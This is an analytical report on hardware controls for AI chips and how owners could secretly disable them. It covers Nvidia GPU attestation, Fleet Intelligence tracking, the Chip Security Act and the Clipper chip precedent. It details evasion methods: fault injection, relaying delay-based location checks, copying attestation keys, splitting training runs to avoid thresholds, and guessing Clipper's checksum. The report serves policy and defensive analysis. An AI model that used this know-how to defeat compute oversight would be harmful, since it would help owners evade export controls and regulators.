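# Can Chip Security Stop the Secret Disabling of On-Chip AI Controls?

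## What on-chip controls are, and what it means to disable one secretly

An on-chip control is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) that limits or reports what the chip does, on behalf of someone other than the chip's owner. Phones use such controls to block unapproved applications. Researchers and legislators now propose them for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies link by the thousand to train and run large AI models. A control might require a licence before the chip runs at full speed, report where the chip is, record how much computation it has done, or limit how many other chips it can exchange data with.

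The owner holds and operates the chip. The verifier relies on the control and may be a manufacturer, a regulator or another state. Their interests can conflict, since an owner who wants to train a forbidden model, or who bought smuggled chips, gains from disabling the control. The worst case for the verifier is secret disabling, in which the owner makes the control ineffective while every report the verifier receives shows it working.

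The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out the early case for governable chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). The paper starts from the problem that smugglers already evade US export controls on AI chips, and that officials can strengthen those controls only by burdening more legitimate buyers. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS found that much of the necessary technology was already on the market and estimated that leading firms could supply the rest in 18 months to four years. It conceded that commercial versions are typically not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

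The idea had reached Congress by late 2026. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The draft does not specify how much of the tracking the chip itself would do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: facility inspections, company attestations (presumably a firm's own assurances, not a chip's signature) and location signals from the chip.

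Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced at the end of November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States will have to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence if they rent out its chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal explained in *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* that the tool is a lightweight program on the customer's servers, with no locator or off-switch built into the chip.

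### Four controls and the parties that would rely on them

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the four main proposals, drawing on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

An operating licence is a small file that permits a chip to do a stated amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. In one version, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The issuer signs each licence so that the owner cannot forge one. Each licence also has a running number, which prevents reuse, and the identity number of the only chip it works on. Export authorities could use licences to make stolen or diverted chips nearly worthless.

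A location report relies on the speed of light. A landmark server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within a distance of *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and measurements from several servers narrow the area. The method can show that a chip is not in China without revealing which building it is in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms sorted by feasibility, cites an estimate that a software version with several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

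A workload record is a signed measurement of the operations a chip has performed, the hours it has been active and the data it has moved to memory. Regulators would want these records because the law already uses such quantities. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and attaches extra duties to it. At present, regulators depend on developers' own figures. Today's chips have counters for many of these quantities, but engineers built them for debugging and the user can reset them.

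A limit on linking chips is meant to restrict the largest training runs, which need fast connections between large numbers of processors. One design sets a fixed group of chips at the factory and allows only slow traffic outside the group. Another gives each chip a cryptographic identity and caps the number of other chips it can link to, and a regulator can raise or lower that cap. States that had agreed not to train models above a certain size could rely on such a limit if each trusted that it was working on the others' chips.

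Manufacturers might want some of these controls for themselves. Customers have bought Nvidia gaming processors in bulk and linked them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. A control would let Nvidia keep its product lines separate.

### How a chip protects a control

All four proposals use protections from ordinary computer security. These protections are built on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered.

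In the factory, the manufacturer burns permanent values into the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. These values typically include a public key (or a fingerprint of one) for checking the manufacturer's code, and a secret unique to that chip. As soon as the power comes on, a small piece of read-only code uses these values. Together, the code and the values form the root of trust, the part of the chip on which all its other security checks depend. Nothing on the chip checks the root of trust itself, and since its code is read-only, the manufacturer cannot correct a mistake in that code after sale.

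The next step is secure boot, in which the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next, and so on until the chip is ready for work. The control is usually part of this signed firmware, as the code that reads the meter or checks the licence. If an owner edits the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not start. Carefully designed chips also reject old firmware versions with valid signatures but known flaws.

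The checks described so far all happen on the chip. To convince a remote verifier, the chip must produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. During start-up, the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of code it loads and signs the list with a secret attestation key. The verifier checks the signature against a register of genuine chips and compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware. Anyone with a copy of the attestation key can sign false statements that pass these checks.

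Finally, the measurements must be protected while the chip is working. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds an entire virtual computer; Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The owner should be unable to read or alter a workload record compiled inside a TEE, even though the owner runs the rest of the computer. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips have versions of most of these parts, which is why many proposals build on them.

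### Three ways for a control to fail

The verifier does not see any of this happen. It receives a signature and infers that the right chip produced it, that the chip ran the approved code, and that the code governed the work that matters. An owner can make any of these inferences false.

**The control is switched off.** The owner defeats the throttle that should slow an unlicensed chip, or tampers with the meter so that it undercounts. One method is fault injection, disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or circuits so that it makes an error, such as skipping a check. Cutting the power at a chosen moment may also cause an undercount, if the chip loses its count before saving it. These attacks are dangerous because they can leave the firmware unchanged. If an error occurs after the chip has fingerprinted its firmware, the attestation still lists approved code and its signature is still valid.

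**The control runs but no longer covers the real work.** Every chip may be intact and every signed statement true. O'Gara and colleagues describe owners who spread a training run over several data centres or providers, add irrelevant computation to disguise it, or leave some of the chips out of their reports. Ansari cites a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that a developer could in theory hide the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Limits on linking chips have a related weakness, because a few tampered devices could carry averaged training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate, while the thousands of other chips would need no tampering. Stronger security on the chip does little against most of this. The verifier needs a full count of the chips and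 a way to add up their reports.

**Another device replies in the chip's place.** If an owner can read a chip's private key and load it onto a second device, that device can reply to the landmark servers from a permitted country while the chip runs elsewhere. The servers then accurately measure the distance to the wrong device. Smugglers have also hidden chips' destinations without any cryptography. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

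### Why a visible failure is a smaller problem

Whether a control works and whether the reports show it working are separate facts, and they combine in four ways.

| | Reports show the control on | Reports show it off, or stop arriving |
|---|---|---|
| **Control is on** | Normal operation | False alarm: the verifier investigates, and the owner may lose working time |
| **Control is off** | **Secret disabling**: the verifier has no reason to act | Visible failure: the verifier knows and can respond |

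After a visible failure, the verifier can withhold the next licence, send an inspector, stop further sales or treat the chip as hostile. O'Gara and colleagues apply this logic to location reports. An owner can always make a chip's position less certain by delaying its replies, but a regulator can assume the chip is in a forbidden place unless its replies rule that out, so the owner gains nothing by delaying or withholding them.

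A verifier who doesn't know that a control has been disabled can't respond. Secret disabling can also leave the verifier worse off than if the control had never existed, because controls are usually part of a bargain. In its December 2024 paper, CNAS proposed that the US government presume approval for sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and presume denial if they did not. A buyer who could secretly defeat the location check would receive chips that the government would otherwise have refused to export.

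The table needs two qualifications. One is that false alarms make real failures easier to miss. AI chips in large clusters break down too often for operators to ignore, and anti-tamper sensors will sometimes trigger for no reason. A verifier who sees dozens of innocent faults a week will be tempted to dismiss the next one without investigating. So a control needs to be reliable as well as hard to attack.

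Visibility helps only against an owner who wants to avoid being caught. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and are indifferent to discovery. A state that has decided to leave an agreement may disable its chips' controls openly, in which case the verifier knows the controls are gone but doesn't get them back. Secret disabling is mainly a problem in the covertly adversarial setting, which probably describes most companies under export rules and most states that still want to be thought compliant.

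Engineers have three kinds of physical defence, each affecting a different part of the table. Tamper resistance makes physical interference hard, which keeps more chips in the top row. Tamper evidence makes interference leave traces. For example, a seal that cannot be closed again does not stop the owner from interfering, but it reveals the interference once someone inspects it. Tamper response makes the device erase its secrets or stop working when it senses interference, so the attacker ends up with an unusable chip instead of an unrestricted one. However, the sensors need power, which a chip in a shipping crate may not have. "Tamper-proof" is a stronger claim. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term for measures that no relevant attacker has the means to overcome, and they doubt that anyone can perfectly guarantee that.

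CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates that put an early form of operating licence on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, and working towards full tamper-proofing in later generations. Relying on tamper evidence is sensible if inspectors can visit, but it means that stopping secret disabling depends on inspections as well as on the chip.

### The owner as attacker

Every security product has a threat model, the list of attackers and attacks it is meant to withstand. Chipmakers developed data-centre TEEs largely for the cloud business, where customers run private code on a stranger's computer. The typical attack in that model comes from software, either another customer's malicious code or a compromised operating system. Ansari, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, notes that sophisticated physical attacks generally fall outside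 the model.

An on-chip control is meant to restrain the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. A remote attacker has to find a way in through the software that the chip exposes, but an owner can cut the power, vary the voltage, measure the chip's power use while it handles a secret key, or open the package and inspect the chip, all without interruption. An owner with ten thousand chips can also ruin a few dozen while learning how to attack the rest, which a thief with one stolen phone cannot do. And while a cloud company that breaks its own trusted execution environment (TEE) betrays its customers, breaking an on-chip control may benefit everyone who works for the owner.

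The electron microscopes and ion beams that laboratories use to inspect and alter circuits are becoming cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Modern chips have finer features and more layers, which makes it harder for attackers to find the right spot and for defenders to find what an attacker has hidden. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need constant cooling, and engineers have not extensively tested these protections on such chips.

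### What different attackers can attempt

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack logic rather than hardware, by modifying firmware where secure boot is weak, rearranging workloads to escape classification, or exploiting mistakes in licence-checking code. Ansari judges that existing techniques can in principle deal with the firmware and licence attacks, if manufacturers enforce them properly.

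Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also carry out selective physical attacks. With commercially available tools, they can infer secret keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions and use voltage faults to corrupt a licence check or an allowance counter. Defences exist, but they require extra circuit area, power and design effort.

Nation-states have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires, edit its circuits with an ion beam and reconstruct its design. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about supply-chain compromise, in which a state weakens an entire production run by planting a flaw during design, manufacture or packaging.

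Ansari therefore proposes that circumvention should cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance would, and that circumvention by a state should leave traces inspectors can find. This standard is modeled on nuclear inspection, which is meant to detect cheating in time rather than make it impossible.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that laboratory attacks do not scale, which is true only of some attacks. Suppose an attack costs *D* to develop and *u* to apply to each chip, and the owner has *N* chips. The cost per chip is *D*/*N* + *u*. If every chip needs weeks under an ion beam, *u* is enormous and Ansari is right. But if the laboratory finds a flaw in the shared read-only code, or a secret common to every chip of the design, *u* may fall close to zero. An illustrative $5 million of research spread over 10,000 chips is $500 per chip, which is small compared with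 the price of an AI accelerator. Security engineers call this a class break, meaning an attack that, once developed, works cheaply on every chip of the same design.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to contain such a break. Manufacturers could vary the design so that one attack works on only a fraction of the chips, and they could rely on the short working life of AI hardware, around three years, to take a broken generation out of use. Both limit the damage after a break, and the second helps only if the manufacturer learns of the flaw in time to remove it from the next generation. The manufacturer may not find out in time, because an owner who has secretly disabled a control has every reason not to report it.

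## What the security of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs covers and leaves open

Nvidia's AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), already have the protections that many proposals would build on. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, these protections have supported a confidential mode that should keep a customer's models and data private from the company running the machine.

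Nvidia has published only an outline of how the security features of its data-centre GPUs work. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver (the software through which a computer operates the GPU), intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. Their machine had two AMD server processors and eight H100s, but it could pass only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, so their results describe a single GPU. They worked entirely through software and had to infer much of what happens inside the GPU.

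### How an H100 starts and identifies itself

Three small processors inside the GPU share the security work. Nvidia calls them the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and the Secure Processor, or SEC2. They start in sequence:

1. Read-only code in the Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature on that processor's firmware. Some boards also carry a separate security chip, which checks the same firmware.
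2. The driver passes the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature before letting it run.
3. That first piece loads the System Processor's main firmware and checks it in turn.
4. The System Processor starts SEC2, according to an Nvidia engineer's forum post. The hand-over happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

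Nvidia burns a different identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and only SEC2 can read it. The GPU signs its routine reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A GPU that starts with different firmware should therefore derive a different attestation key. If a firmware flaw leaks the attestation key, an update can replace both the firmware and the key. But anyone who extracted the fused secret, which no update can replace, could presumably derive the attestation key for any firmware version.

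An attestation report from an H100 contains 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with a list of expected ones downloaded from Nvidia. So a verifier has to trust Nvidia at every step. That may suit the US government, but a rival state would probably want to rely on something other than Nvidia.

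Confidential mode is a setting that the GPU can store in a small memory chip on the board, and a change takes effect only at the next reset. Once the mode is on, a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the chip. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read every location in the 16-megabyte window that exposes the registers to the host computer, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the locations returned a value. With it on, 0.02% did, and almost all the rest returned zero.

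That still left 1,042 readable locations. Nvidia has published no full description of its registers, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of these are harmless. They also cannot tell which processor switches on confidential mode and signs the reports, because an Nvidia talk named the Foundation Security Processor while the company's patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider this unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It matters more to a verifier who wants to review the code a control would depend on, because the verifier would first have to know where that code runs.

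### What the tests found

The researchers examined six routes by which data passes between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine while the GPU is running. All six cross a connection that the host computer can monitor and interfere with, so sensitive data needs encryption or a signature.

Nvidia encrypts the contents of the driver's commands to the System Processor but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, including the pointers that mark the next message in the queue. An attacker who controls the host could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, even without being able to read them. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its signals that a job is finished travel unprotected. An attacker could tamper with these signals, including the one confirming that memory has been erased.

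The other results were less serious or incomplete. The time taken by large transfers revealed some information about their size. Memory faults exposed one pointer, which the researchers rated a low risk. They could not assess the route through Nvidia's CUDA software, which carries most AI work, because the relevant code is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the remaining unencrypted information.

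A control built on these channels would have the same gaps. For example, if a workload meter sent its readings through a queue like the one for driver commands, an owner might be able to drop or repeat genuine readings. The designer would have to number the readings inside the encrypted part so that the verifier could detect a missing or repeated one.

The study provides little evidence about the security of the parts a control would need most. Gu and colleagues mapped the start-up checks and the attestation process, but they did not try to run unsigned firmware or extract a key. That they reported no break therefore doesn't show that the start-up checks would stop a determined owner.

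### A threat model that trusts the wrong party

Nvidia's threat model assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, intercept traffic to the GPU, load other firmware onto it or pull it out of its slot. But it treats the confidential virtual machine as trusted. That machine has full authority to configure the GPU and holds the session keys that protect the traffic between them. In a cloud, the customer runs the virtual machine and the cloud company runs the rest of the computer. The owner of a chip under an on-chip control can run both, so encrypting the traffic doesn't restrain an owner who already has the keys.

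Confidential mode may even hinder a verifier. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that Nvidia's performance-tracing tools switch off automatically in this mode and that the GPU restricts its fine-grained timers. Nvidia imposes these limits because detailed timings can reveal private data. A verifier who wanted a workload record would need Nvidia to build an exception that did not expose the customer's work.

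The threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its wiring or memory. Gu and colleagues argue that dense, multi-layer packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring for a cloud customer whose data is on one particular GPU, but not for a verifier, because an owner with spare GPUs can destroy some while attempting the attack. The researchers did not test voltage or power attacks.

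An attacker might also tamper with a control through the GPU's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which lets it change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers demonstrated this on Nvidia workstation cards in 2025, and further attacks on GPUs followed in 2026. Such flips could corrupt a control after start-up, and the firmware fingerprints would still be correct because they are taken earlier. Engineers think data-centre GPUs are more resistant because they use a different kind of memory, stacked beside the processor, and recent versions of it correct isolated bit errors internally. That resistance is not guaranteed, because error correction can fail if enough bits flip together.

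Finally, the GPU's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and anyone who compromises that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The TEE.fail attack exploited this dependence, using keys stolen from the processor to undermine Nvidia's attestation, as "How stolen attestation keys undid Intel SGX and TDX" explains.

### What Blackwell adds

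Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, closes a large gap in the encryption of traffic between GPUs. Training a big model requires many GPUs to exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. When Nvidia added confidential operation across several H100s, it encrypted their traffic with the main processor but left the NVLink traffic readable to preserve speed. Blackwell can encrypt both. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs with the encryption on and off. Encryption slowed well-configured systems answering users' requests by 1% to 3%, and training on all eight GPUs by 10% to 13%.

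The two authors measured only performance and assumed the security worked. Their training figure still matters for controls. If a rule required confidential mode during training, losing a tenth of their computing power would give owners a strong incentive to evade it. If the mode stayed optional, owners could have an innocent reason to switch it off, namely to avoid that loss, so the verifier could learn nothing from finding it off.

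A second improvement has taken longer. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to let the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly, which would remove the shared buffers where they had found exposed information. According to release notes for a later Nvidia driver, both GPU generations still used the buffers. Asad and Grunseid found them in use on the B200 in June 2026, although Linux had initial support for direct access by then.

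Another difference between the GPU generations may be the most useful one for a verifier. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the instructions for its fleet-monitoring software, Blackwell and newer GPUs can supply attestations to that software while confidential mode is off. Hopper GPUs can run the software, but without attestation. A verifier who relied on this software would receive signed evidence from the newer chips but only ordinary software reports from the H100s already in use.

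### Fleet Intelligence as a working control

That monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to a location control now operating on AI chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres running smoothly. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read information from a GPU but not change the GPU's settings. The company added that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. (Chinese suspicions on that point come up in "Leaked signing keys and hidden circuits".)

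Nvidia says that in the finished product, the program on each server, called an agent, sends data on temperature, power use, faults and workload to a cloud service. On newer GPUs, the agent also collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed by the GPU. Nvidia's servers compare these measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer asks.

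On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a requirement that turned this maintenance tool into an export safeguard. Some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would also check customers' sites after delivery.

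Nvidia's press release, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, gives customers an important role by describing a tool with which they "verify the identity and location of their products". Nvidia has not announced a start date or the precise method of checking locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty.

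The service combines several kinds of information, and an owner could falsify some of them much more easily than others.

| Information | Where it comes from | What an owner would need to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The site, state or country listed for a machine | The operator enters it | A false entry |
| Temperature, power use and workload | An open-source agent on the operator's server | Probably a modified copy of the agent |
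| Integrity of the GPU's firmware, on Blackwell and later | Measurements that the GPU signs | The GPU's key, or a flaw in its start-up checks |
| Estimated location | Reportedly, the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers | Depends on whether the GPU signs the timed reply |

The first row follows from Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the operator places it in a "compute zone", which can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. This is a sensible way to organise a dashboard, but as evidence against smuggling it shows only where the operator claims the machine is.

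The second row reflects where the agent runs, which is a server the operator fully controls. The GPU's signature covers the GPU's firmware and settings, and nothing in Nvidia's description indicates that it also covers the agent, the program that collects and forwards the data. The operator can uninstall the agent, but that should stop the reports, and Nvidia can see and investigate the failure. Modifying the agent so that it kept sending plausible figures would be secret disabling.

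A daily integrity check is frequent enough to detect smuggling, since shipping a server abroad usually takes longer than a day. It would be much weaker at enforcing a rule about what the chip may compute, because an owner might restart the GPU with altered firmware after one check and restore the approved version before the next. Even a perfect location report doesn't identify who is using the chip, and a company can rent GPUs abroad without importing any. TecnoAndroid reports that new Commerce Department rules on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

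### What the Chip Security Act requires

Nvidia announced its new measures the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress, which was close to passing the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November, it was also in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In December, congressional leaders cleared it for the final defence bill with little change to its text, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

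The bill's central duty, in a text from 28 June 2026 published by the House Rules Committee (2026), is that the Commerce Department must, within a year of the bill becoming law, require exported chips of the covered types to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The mechanism need not be on the chip, despite its name. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reported that the committee's version does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch. It lets existing security practices count as a mechanism and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness. An earlier draft from July 2025, also published by the House Rules Committee, listed on-site audits and companies' own certifications as mechanisms,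 alongside location checks based on network delay.

Some supporters describe a stricter requirement. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reported. The text sets a goal and leaves the method to Commerce officials, who will have to decide which attackers a "reliable" check must withstand. Fleet Intelligence might satisfy a lenient reading even on Hopper GPUs, which cannot sign its reports, but a strict reading might disqualify it for every GPU generation.

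The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would need to approve $12 million in spending on the programme from 2026 to 2031. That would not pay for many inspectors abroad, so the evidence would probably come from the chipmakers and their customers.

The same defence package contains the AI Overwatch Act. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported a 42–2 committee vote in January for the House bill. The bill would set two levels of chip performance. Exports above the lower level would need a Commerce Department licence, and sales to countries of concern would become illegal at the higher level. Congress could block an individual licence by passing a joint resolution. Unlike the operating licences described earlier, an export licence is a legal permission to ship a chip, and the chip never checks it.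 The government still needs a way to find out where an exported chip went.

### What a delay measurement locates

Communication delay is the obvious way to estimate a GPU's location, and Nvidia has apparently adopted it. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, explained that Fleet Intelligence uses the delay between a GPU and Nvidia's servers. This is reportedly about as accurate as looking up an internet address.

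An internet address is poor evidence of a chip's location if the owner is dishonest. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired proposal for an internet standard, warns that people can easily falsify this evidence by routing their traffic through an intermediary. Measuring signal delay can provide better evidence, because an owner can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

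Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which is 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server sends a challenge and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the responder is within

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km.

The earlier figure of 1,500 kilometres is based on the speed of light in a vacuum. It remains the safer limit, since a radio link can carry signals at almost that speed. The 1,000-kilometre limit holds only if the signal travelled through ordinary fibre the whole way. Real cables also take detours, so the responder is usually much closer than either limit.

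Whether this is precise enough depends on the server's distance from China. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China under the fibre assumption, or 1 millisecond at the vacuum speed.

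The time the chip takes to sign its reply uses up part of this allowance. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, a chip next to the server appears to be up to 400 kilometres away. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who found a faster way to sign could then hide up to 400 kilometres of real distance. It is safer to subtract nothing and place more servers near the chips.

Even a perfect measurement locates only the device that replied. It locates the chip only if the timed reply contains a signature that nobody could have prepared in advance and the signing key exists only inside the chip.

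Suppose someone smuggles a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, and leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia. If Nvidia's server measures the delay with unsigned messages and requests the attestation separately, the computer can answer the timing messages at once and forward the attestation request to Shenzhen. The GPU's reply arrives later, with a genuine signature and the correct firmware fingerprints. The server then has a valid signature and a short delay, but they came from machines in different countries. None of this requires opening the GPU or copying a key.

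This trick, called a relay, works because an attestation identifies the chip that signed it, not the machine at the other end of the connection. To prevent it, the server must send an unpredictable challenge and time the signed answer. Forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen and back would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, or about 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the delay would reveal the move.

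The timed signature still fails if the owner copies the GPU's key onto a small device in Kuala Lumpur. More servers would only locate that device more precisely. The verifier might notice two devices using the same identity at once, but the owner could keep the GPU offline and let only the copy reply. The remaining check is then to visit the address and look for the GPU.

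## How the Clipper chip and Nvidia's mining limiter were defeated without opening the chip

An owner who forwards Nvidia's messages to a smuggled GPU does not alter the GPU. Two earlier products had controls that some users did not want, and people got around both without opening a chip. The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, encrypted phone calls and data but gave the police a way to decrypt them. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter slowed the company's gaming cards when they mined cryptocurrency.

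### How Clipper gave the police a copy of the key

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls well enough to defeat a wiretap. The US government worried that criminals would buy it and persuaded AT&T to use a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) instead, as Blaze (2011) recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. In return, the government bought a large number of the devices, at over $1,000 each. It also let manufacturers export products containing the chip, although US law then treated strong encryption as a munition.

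The scheme was a form of key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. Every Clipper chip had its own secret unit key, and two federal agencies were to hold half of it each. When two chips began a conversation, they used a temporary 80-bit session key to encrypt it. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
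- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number computed from the session key and other data, which let the receiving chip detect a wrong or altered field (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen to a call, the police would intercept it and use the family key to read the serial number. With legal authorisation, they would then obtain the two halves of the unit key, decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call.

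Users had a reason to leave the access field out, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field that passed its check. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside was correct.

### A check that users could pass by guessing

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this check in 1994. The NSA had given him prototype plug-in cards for computers, built around a close relative of the Clipper chip. He used only the card's normal software interface and did not try to break the cipher or examine the hardware (Blaze, 1994, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*).

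The card correctly rejected access fields from earlier sessions and fields with a single altered bit. However, a 16-bit checksum has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender's card could run the same test as the receiver's, which meant that a user could try random strings in private until one passed. Each trial took about 38 milliseconds, so the expected time was

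65,536 × 0.038 s ≈ 2,490 s ≈ 42 minutes.

Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the method, and apart from the delay it worked just like the approved version. He expected that once someone had written such a program, other people would need little skill to install it.

This method didn't need the recipient's cooperation, because their unmodified device would accept the false field. Blaze also described quicker methods for two people who both ran altered software. In one, the recipient's chip could generate an access field and load it back into itself, so the sender never had to transmit one. But a wiretapper would notice that the field was missing.

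Guessing suited email, fax and stored files better than phone calls, because few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection. Frankel and Yung also noted in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* that both phones in a call had to send an access field for the same session key. The police could therefore have used the honest party's field. In an article archived by the digital-rights group EFF, AT&T argued that telephone users, unlike users of the card, could not reach the access field.

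### What the police would have seen

If the police decrypted a guessed field with the family key, they would find a valid checksum, a random serial number, and a random string where the encrypted session key should be. The chips at both ends would be intact, and the recipient's chip would have accepted the field. This is secret disabling because the control no longer works, but the only automatic check on it still passes.

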